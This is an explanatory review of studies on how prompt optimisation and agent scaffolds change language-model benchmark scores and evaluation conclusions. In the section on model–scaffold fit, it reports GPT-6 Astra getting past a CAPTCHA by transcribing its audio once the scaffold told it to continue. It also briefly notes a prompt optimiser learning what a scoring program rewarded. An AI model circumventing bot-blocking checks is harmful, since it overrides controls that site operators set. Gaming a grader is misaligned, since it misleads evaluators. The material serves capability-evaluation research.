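Aali and colleagues, at Stanford, studied whether the choice of prompt changes the conclusions drawn from a leaderboard. They worked with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmarking framework whose public leaderboards typically use one fixed prompt for all models. Of their seven benchmarks, four were medical and three were general: MMLU-Pro (many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K.

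The experiment covered five prompting methods. The default was HELM's prompt, which has no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. The second method put the same instructions in the layout of DSPy, a software library for building and optimising prompts. The third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two, BFRS and MIPROv2, also had the model reason. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

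| Model | HELM default | DSPy layout | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

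The average across the six models was 60.5% with the default, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the two optimisers. Switching from the default to each model's best method raised scores by between 2.3 points (o3-mini) and 12.6 points (Qwen3 4B). These gains are slightly too high, because Aali and colleagues picked the best method using the same test scores.

The result for o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, needs a different explanation. Its best average came from DSPy's layout alone, without a request for reasoning or any optimisation. Much of the improvement was on GPQA, where its score rose from 57.6% to 66.6% with the new layout. A change of layout can't add knowledge of graduate-level science, so the lower default score may be due to a formatting problem or some other difference between the runs.

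The optimisers sometimes lowered scores. MIPROv2 cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, while plain chain of thought raised it to 68.5%. That benchmark had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions, which makes it easy to pick a bad prompt by chance. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored 52.5% with chain of thought but 49.3% with BFRS and 47.8% with MIPROv2. On Medec, a test of finding errors in clinical notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with every other method than with the default.

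Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro. It beat the default for five of the six models, but it beat plain chain of thought for only two of them, GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o scored 73.2% with GEPA and 67.6% with chain of thought, while Qwen3 4B did 11 points worse with GEPA than with chain of thought.

### Was the default prompt too weak?

One objection to this study is that its default prompt lacked chain of thought, a standard technique since 2022. The results support this objection, since adding a request for reasoning accounts for almost all of the average gain and the optimisers add only 0.1 points more. Making chain of thought the default would reduce the average elicitation gap from about six points to less than one.

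A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the effect of chain of thought from that of the rest of the prompt. Aali and colleagues tested the default, BFRS and MIPROv2 prompts with and without chain of thought on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's average score from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%. Once the models reasoned, the choice of prompt made very little difference. The gains from reasoning fit Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical results on problems that take many steps.

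The objection is weaker for leaderboards, because people compare models using the scores HELM publishes, which come from prompts without chain of thought. It is strong for capability evaluations, because an evaluator who already lets the model reason would have learned very little from the optimisers in this study. They helped the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, a little more. On IFEval, another test of following instructions, it scored 75.3% with chain of thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

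The ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model was given its best prompt. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with the default prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% with the best prompts, and the confidence intervals of the new scores don't overlap. The change in ranking on MedCalc-Bench is less convincing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3-mini to 0.6 points ahead, with a margin of error of about three points. Closing a 13-point gap is still important.

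Aali and colleagues ran each optimiser only once per model and benchmark, so their confidence intervals don't account for random variation between optimiser runs. They also capped answers at fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning on hard problems. The models could probably have done better with longer answers, whatever the prompt.

### Rankings on business tasks

Sadjoli and colleagues, at the software company SAP and at Stanford, optimised prompts separately for each of five models and checked how the rankings changed. All five models came out in 2024, and the team withheld their names for confidentiality. They tested the models on GSM8K, OpenBookQA, MMLU and five of SAP's own datasets, which cover tasks such as writing database queries and extracting data from delivery notes. The team used TextGrad to improve the instructions on all eight datasets, and MIPRO to improve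 instructions and examples together on the three public ones.

They measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau. Five models make ten pairs. If *C* pairs keep their order, *D* pairs switch and there are no ties,

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / 10

A tau of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, −1 means it reversed, and unrelated rankings average 0. The mean was 0.23 with TextGrad and 0.36 with MIPRO, so roughly six or seven of the ten pairs kept their order, compared with five expected by chance. Results varied widely between datasets, with a tau of 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant and −0.40 for a task in which the model plays a consultant.

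These correlations are weak evidence that optimisation reshuffles the models almost completely. With only five models, tau is very noisy, and two unrelated rankings often have a tau of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. Small differences can also reorder models that are nearly tied. On OpenBookQA, the models were already very good and optimisation seemed to bring no benefit, yet TextGrad still produced a tau of −0.11. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so we don't know how well the rankings from two runs of the same optimiser would agree.

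The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, became the best of the five on GSM8K with either optimiser. On the delivery notes, a better prompt stopped one of the closed models from misreading the instructions and returning empty values. The optimisers raised the best score on every dataset, by 6.9% on one set of questions about product documentation, but lowered some models' scores on particular tasks. MIPRO found no new prompt for one model on MMLU.

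The paper makes a good case that a company choosing a model should tune the prompt for each candidate. It is less useful for judging current models, because all five models it covers are from 2024. Sadjoli and colleagues also studied mainly chat models and left out newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The hidden names also make the results difficult for others to check.

### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

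In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues at the research institute imec tested newer models and repeated each experiment three times. They took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and held out half for testing. The model received each position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and returned one move. A puzzle that required several moves counted as solved only if the model found all of them.

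All the searches started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Four of the six optimisers were GEPA, MIPROv2, a random search like BFRS over examples, and a simpler version that bootstraps examples without the search. The other two were SIMBA, which compares successful and failed attempts and adds either a rule or an example to the prompt, and COPRO, which rewrites only the instructions. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy with the starting prompt and with the best and worst optimisers.

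| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser | Any significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 27.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (prompt unchanged) | 23.2 | No |
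| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 28.9 | No |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points with SIMBA and overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, both of which had started more than five points ahead. No other model gained more than about two points. For Luna, no optimiser found a prompt that improved on the original, and the bootstrapped examples lowered its score by 8.5 points.

Average accuracy rose in 25 of the 43 combinations of model and optimiser, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. These counts exclude combinations where the optimiser returned the original prompt in all three runs. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant. Lesort and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about two such gains, so at least some of them are real. GEPA helped most consistently, raising average accuracy for six of the eight models, while MIPROv2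 lowered scores more often than it raised them.

Output length may explain the pattern. Of the four models with significant gains, Flash Lite, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 14 tokens per move with the starting prompt, barely more than the move itself. The fourth, Jev, doesn't write text and only chooses from the legal moves. Luna used about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark more than 8,000, and neither gained significantly. Perhaps a model that reasons at length considers checks and captures without being prompted to. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered immediately and gained almost nothing, so a lack of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a prompt will help.

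Chain of thought probably can't explain the gains in this study, because the prompt required a single move without any written reasoning and the optimisers couldn't change that requirement. Flash Lite's best prompts were about three-quarters examples and one-quarter chess advice.

Lesort and colleagues gave each selected prompt to the other models to test whether it contained general chess advice or suited only one model. Average accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. Jev's prompt helped all seven other models, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the best score DeepSeek had reached with prompts tuned for it. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, made five of the seven others worse. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on one model and uses it for all could therefore underestimate some of them.

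The team also had three of the improved models play up to ten moves from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They scored each move by how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice. The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models (from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn for Flash Lite), but the changes were well within the variation between runs. So a prompt that helped a model solve chess puzzles didn't clearly help it play chess, which suggests the gain was narrow.

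### Studies that find little or no gain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimisation methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of these 72 runs, the model scored lower than it had without optimisation, which is roughly what one would expect if optimisation did nothing. The failure rate was even higher with Amazon's Nova Lite. But on one of the four tasks, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the success of optimisation more to the task than to the method.

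In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) studied reasoning models. They tested four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, on Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain. On 190 held-out GPQA questions, the model scored 87% with the plain prompt, and GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none. On AIME, the model solved all 60 problems without help, so no prompt could have improved its score.

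Their explanation is that better prompts can fix problems with format and instructions but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for too small a token budget. To test the claim about token budgets, they limited the model's output to 150 tokens. Its score on one task fell to 0.15 out of 1, and no prompt brought it back up. The claim about knowledge is harder to establish from these experiments, because a prompt can supply facts and the optimisers may have failed to find useful ones.

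The searches were also very small. Unless they stated otherwise, Yang and Li used five training examples, eight validation examples and 20 held-out examples, and allowed eight rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues allowed GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,000 rollouts per benchmark. The GPQA comparison was much larger than the others, but even it couldn't reliably detect a gain of two or three points. The study is decent evidence that a search this small does little for this model, but it doesn't rule out gains from a longer one.

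The one large exception was a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-6 from 0.70 to 0.84 although the other searches had found no improvement. The new prompt included style rules that GEPA had worked out from the scoring feedback. Without those rules, the score fell to 0.81, so about 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from learning what the scoring program rewarded. Yang and Li attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. This split is rough because it comes from a single search on a small set of tasks.

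Yang and Li also found that the same prompt for the same model scored 87% on GPQA and then, 48 hours later, 65%. They traced the drop to a change by the company serving the model, and the old behaviour later returned. This problem could affect many other studies, because researchers who test the default prompt on one day and the optimised prompt on another could easily mistake such a change for a gain or loss from optimisation. Aali and colleagues took some of their baselines from HELM's public leaderboard instead of rerunning them, so their comparisons are open to this error.

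Optimisers also do poorly with little data in other experiments. *MAGE* (2026) reports that, with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimiser that learned from written feedback. Evaluators who have only a few dozen expensive test tasks may therefore get better results from a prompt written carefully by hand than from an automatic search.

### Which tasks respond, and how prompts do harm

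The large gains are often on retrieval tasks. In *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer*, a separately trained model writes prompts for a ReAct agent whose weights stay fixed. The prompts improved the agent's answers on HotpotQA by 11 points but helped little on GSM8K math problems. This would make sense if prompts mainly provide instructions for using the system around the model. A search agent needs instructions about what its tool returns and when to stop searching, while the goal of a math word problem is already clear from its text.

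Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tried to identify which prompt edits help. They collected 2,095 before-and-after pairs of prompts from MIPROv2 runs on five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding general admonitions such as "make sure to" was associated with a loss of about ten points on arithmetic problems, and demanding brevity was associated with a loss of about eight points on logic problems. Encouraging the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about six points on tasks with many sequential steps.

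These are correlations, and optimisers tend to add admonitions when a prompt is already failing. Most of the arithmetic loss also came from one dataset, where the models started near the maximum score. The finding about brevity is easier to believe, because a model that keeps its answer short has less room to work out the steps.

The same change can help one system and hurt another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one change to a chatbot's configuration improved its recognition of users' intentions by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third.

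An optimiser can also make a bad prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started the optimiser GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. GEPA relies on a language model to diagnose why an answer failed, and here that model evidently missed the defect. An evaluator who saw only the final score might conclude that the model being tested was poor at arithmetic even after a serious attempt at elicitation.

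Prompts still matter for reasoning models, even though these models show only small gains in most of these studies. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME without removing any information the model needed. The prompt it found mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failures came from the answer format rather than the mathematics. The instructions said to end with "### <final answer>", and the model usually printed those words literally instead of its answer. The evaluators could see this mistake by reading the outputs, but the score alone would have looked like a lack of mathematical ability.

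## Controlled experiments on scaffolds

To measure the effect of a scaffold, researchers run one model on the same tasks with two or more ready-made scaffolds and compare the scores. Each scaffold has its own prompts, tools and stopping rules, so switching scaffolds changes many things at once. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds is at most a point or two in some experiments and almost 40 points in others. The largest gaps mostly come from one scaffold working badly with one model. There is much less evidence that elaborate scaffolds beat simple ones.

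### Scaffolds with several roles

In the ReAct loop, the model has a single role. Other scaffolds divide the work among several roles, usually by calling the same model with a different prompt for each. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a system single-agent if one instance of a model controls the whole loop, even when it uses tools or criticises its own work. In a multi-agent system, several instances send each other messages.

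In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first reads the task and writes a detailed plan without access to tools. The scaffold then puts the plan in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools.

A Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold can change the plan along the way. Each round has three steps:

1. The planner reads the question and the work so far and lists what to do next.
2. The actor follows the list, using tools, and submits an answer.
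3. The rater accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the planner revises the list.

At each step of METR's Triframe scaffold, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action.

Because the same model plays every role, these multi-agent designs add no knowledge of the task. They can catch mistakes, but they also require extra model calls and can lose information between roles. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which reports a preregistered test, concludes that anyone proposing a multi-agent design for agents that serve users should have to show that it helps.

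### Five models on GAIA

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants with questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace tested five models on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times with each of the ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

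Most of the others failed because Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library couldn't read. This ended 314 runs, all of which used Anthropic models with one of the two multi-role scaffolds. Starace therefore calculated the results twice, once counting these runs as wrong and once leaving them out. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

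| Model | Level 1, faulty runs wrong | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs wrong | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, but this 28-point gap is probably somewhat too large. The 84% excludes 43 runs that ended because of the fault, which tended to occur after the scaffold had shortened a session and removed earlier web addresses. Those runs were therefore probably long ones on difficult questions. If they had succeeded only as often as the ReAct runs did, the gap would be about 23 points. Counting them all as wrong would reduce it to 14 points, but that is too harsh.

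Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. The first was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, and Haiku did.

The second prediction was that the strongest models would depend less on the scaffold. The effect differed between models by far more than chance would explain, but not in the predicted direction. Excluding the faulty runs, the gap at Level 1 shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but at Level 2 Opus has the largest gap of all. Part of this pattern may be because Opus scores above 80% on Level 1 with every scaffold, which leaves less room for a difference. GPT-5.5, also among the strongest models, has small gaps at both levels, so the evidence against this prediction comes mainly from Anthropic's models at Level 2.

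The third prediction was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. With the faulty runs left out, Anthropic's models scored 19 to 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2, while the gains for Gemini (6 points) and GPT-5.5 (2 points) were within the margin of error. The last prediction was that planning first would help with questions about attached documents. The results did not support it, although only 16 questions had such documents.

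### How much of the GAIA gap comes from the design

The ReAct baseline also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the two multi-role scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the scaffold design.

The two multi-role scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is less confounded. At Level 2, excluding the faulty runs, Opus 4.7 scored only about one point higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, which is well within the margin of error. Its headline gap of 28 points therefore appears only in a comparison where the tools differed, and a better search tool might explain most of it.

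Haiku's result is better evidence that scaffold design matters. Haiku scored 51% at Level 2 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 25% with planner-then-executor. Gemini scored higher with planner-then-executor, at 86% compared with 75% for Planner-Actor-Rater. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing Haiku would have underestimated Gemini's score by 11 points.

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gains over ReAct. At Level 2 the models averaged 22 tool calls with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor, and they also wrote the most text with ReAct. Some of ReAct's extra calls may come from working through a browser page by page.

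Starace had planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off to save money. This could make the multi-role scaffolds look better than they would in a current evaluation, because a reasoning model may already do some of the planning and checking that these scaffolds add. Similarly, in the experiments on prompts, most models that already reasoned at length made small gains.

In a much smaller experiment, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Here too, ReAct came last: all three models did worst with it. One model's scores differed by 27 points between scaffolds, but each model attempted only 15 tasks with each scaffold, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks.

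### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into optimising their coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. If this kind of engineering brought out much hidden ability, these scaffolds should beat a simple loop. In February 2026, METR tested whether they did by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

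METR ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, then compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It used a bootstrap, randomly resampling the results many times and counting how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

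METR tested whether the products needed more tokens. It had allowed Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per task, and the model's results with Claude Code were still improving near that limit. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest that products that work well for programmers might not help in an evaluation because the user who would normally step in is absent. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by reporting to a user who didn't exist and offering to do further work. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution wasn't very good and submitted it anyway.

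One weakness of METR's experiment is that it didn't include GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may use Codex better. METR also describes its connections to both products as rough. The plainer scaffolds may have had a small advantage too, because METR's preliminary measurements suggested that ReAct suits Opus 4.5 better than Triframe, and that Triframe suits GPT-5 better. Still, METR had seen no major improvement from the products in earlier tests with three other models. For these models and tasks, an evaluator who uses a simple scaffold probably misses little that Claude Code or Codex would reveal, though some other scaffold might do better than all four.

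### Coding agents and repeated runs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. It kept most of the prompt the same and ran each combination once.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
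| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |

For the same model, success rates differ between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. Only the 8-point difference is distinguishable from chance, and just barely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. The number of tokens per solved task differs by a factor of about 40.

That factor is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,000 tokens per attempted task over 18 turns, or roughly 700 per turn. A scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation so far at every turn, and 700 tokens would hardly cover the instructions. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out text that is sent to the model again. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

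The models also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. With Goose, both models usually stopped when they were stuck. With OpenHands, they more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and with OpenCode, they more often ran out of time. These patterns are useful to safety evaluators because a run that ends at a time limit is weaker evidence of a missing ability than one in which the model tried everything and gave up.

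In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A model solves a slightly different set of tasks each time it runs, so a single run of each model with each scaffold can't show how much of a difference is due to the scaffold. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs with nothing changed and compared the differences between scaffolds with the variation between these identical runs.

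On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared each pair of scaffolds on four models and could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons.

A single run can mislead, as Liu and Han's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show. In the model's first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When Liu and Han combined the runs, no significant difference remained.

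A short calculation shows how many tasks such comparisons need. If two runs disagree on a share *f* of *n* tasks and their scores differ by *d*, the standard error of the difference is about

√((*f* − *d*²) / *n*)

When *f* is 0.13 and *d* is small, the standard error is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. A difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an experiment to detect it four times out of five. That is roughly five points with 445 tasks and 15 points with 45. A 15-point difference is impossible here, because two runs that disagree on 13% of the tasks can't differ by more than 13 points. The 50 tasks in Vats and Golev's experiment are too few for the same reason.

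Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports larger effects on SWE-bench Verified, where switching scaffolds changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Liu and Han also found some large effects, but only for particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The probable cause is a limit on the length of each response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode didn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed.

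With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the larger set, so even for one model, the gap didn't carry over to other tasks from the same benchmark.

The difference in cost between scaffolds also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator with a tight token budget might therefore get a lower score from an expensive scaffold than from a cheaper one, even if the two would score equally well with more tokens.

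### When a model and a scaffold don't fit

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between scaffolds. They ran five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude models with Claude Code and GPT models with Codex. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on their hardest benchmark, a 63-task subset of Terminal-Bench 4.

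| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | Not tested |

Claude scores eight points higher than GPT with OpenHands and 30 points lower with PI. Each combination ran only once, but Claude's scores with the two scaffolds differ by 17 tasks, far more than one would expect from rerunning the same scaffold.

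The transcripts show how some of these failures happened. In a task from another of the benchmarks, Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left. With PI, it ran the image editor GIMP with a script that didn't tell GIMP to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so the command kept running until the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. With openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the quit command was missing, checked the image that GIMP had already written and passed.

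openJiuwen's time limit removed an obstacle without teaching the model anything about image editing. On two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs ended with a command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

Other models didn't need the same help. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, and PI was its best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks. So the features a scaffold needs depend partly on the mistakes the model tends to make, which an evaluator can find by reading failed runs.

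A scaffold can also affect whether a model attempts a step. In one task GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. With three of the scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two of these scaffolds ended the run there, and the model failed the task. The third, openJiuwen, automatically replied with a general message to continue, and did so again when the model stopped a second time. GPT-6 Astra then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. An evaluator who saw only the two failures might have concluded that the model couldn't get past a CAPTCHA.

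*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as updating business records and cleaning data. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose, where its problems included trouble selecting tools.

They also tested whether choosing a scaffold for each model improves results. They chose scaffolds on one set of tasks, then compared them with a single shared scaffold on held-out tasks. Choosing per model changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, although it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. One good general scaffold therefore does nearly as well on average as a separate choice for every model. Most of the gap of 5 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds seems to come from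 avoidably poor scaffolds and from luck.

### Getting a model to keep working

Small changes to a scaffold can matter more when a task has no natural end. In one set of experiments, researchers had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, write a prompt for a smaller model that writes poems. A judge, also Opus 4.6, scored the poems according to preferences hidden from the agent. The agent could have the judge score batches of poems, up to a fixed number of scores, and use the results to improve its prompt. After the agent submitted a final prompt, the researchers measured how well new poems written with it scored.

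The task resembles other optimisation work, such as making a program run faster, in which the model can measure its progress and has to decide when to stop. By default, the model stopped too early, and it used a smaller share of its allowed score requests as the limit rose. A general prompt and a change to the scaffold roughly doubled its final result at every limit.

The prompt told the model that the task was learnable and that a nearly perfect result was possible, and advised it to try different ideas and compare them carefully. It gave no information about what the judge liked. Adding only the part about what was possible raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale.

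They also tried four changes to the scaffold:

- **Handoff:** when the agent submits, the scaffold starts a fresh session with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.
- **Context compaction:** the scaffold summarises the older part of the session every 40,000 tokens.
- **Work harder:** the scaffold saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it.
- **Submission gate:** the agent must use 95% of its scores before the final evaluation.

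Handoff and context compaction, which give the model a fresh start, worked best. With the submission gate, the model wasted scores by testing old prompts on very large batches. When told to work harder, it usually wrote that it had run out of ideas, with more than half of its scores unused on average.

These changes did not give the model a solution, and they helped with all five judges the researchers tried. The gains depend partly on extra computation. With 1,000 scores available, the model continued for longer with handoff and compaction, using about 2.4 times as many tokens as with the improved prompt alone, while the improvement per token stayed about the same.

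This is still a real elicitation gap for a capability evaluation. With larger allowances, the model ended the default runs itself and left much of the allowance unused, so raising the limit further would not have helped. The size of the gap may differ on other kinds of tasks, because all the experiments involved learning a judge's taste. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager assigned work to other agents, didn't help.

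### Why the studies disagree

A poor baseline can make almost any scaffold look good. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested GLM 5.1 on software repairs with a scaffold called OpenClaw. When the model had to write its changes as text in a strict format, it solved 19.3% of the tasks. Small errors, such as a wrong line number, made otherwise reasonable repairs unusable. When the model could edit the files directly and the software recorded the changes, it solved 71.2%, a gain of 52 points.

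Limited memory can also handicap a baseline. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model that could read only 20,480 tokens at a time. A scaffold that shortened old tool results as space ran out, and stepped in when the model repeated itself, raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current models can often read far more than that. In Li and colleagues' experiments, openJiuwen needed to compress the session in only one of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench runs. METR's plain scaffolds had no comparable handicap, which may be one reason Claude Code and Codex improved on them so little.

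Training can make a model perform much better with one scaffold than with others. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) reports that developers of open models have trained them almost entirely on records from OpenHands. These models do well with OpenHands but much worse with other scaffolds, while the same models without this training show no such difference. The evidence is mixed on whether large commercial models also do best with their developers' scaffolds. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude did best with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra never did best with Codex.

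Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models, and the type of task may explain why. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, while Starace found the largest gap for Opus 4.7 on harder questions. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns among ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. A complex scaffold mainly helped the weaker models on software repairs, but only the stronger models could use it reliably on more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. The models ran without their reasoning mode, so the pattern may differ for models that reason.

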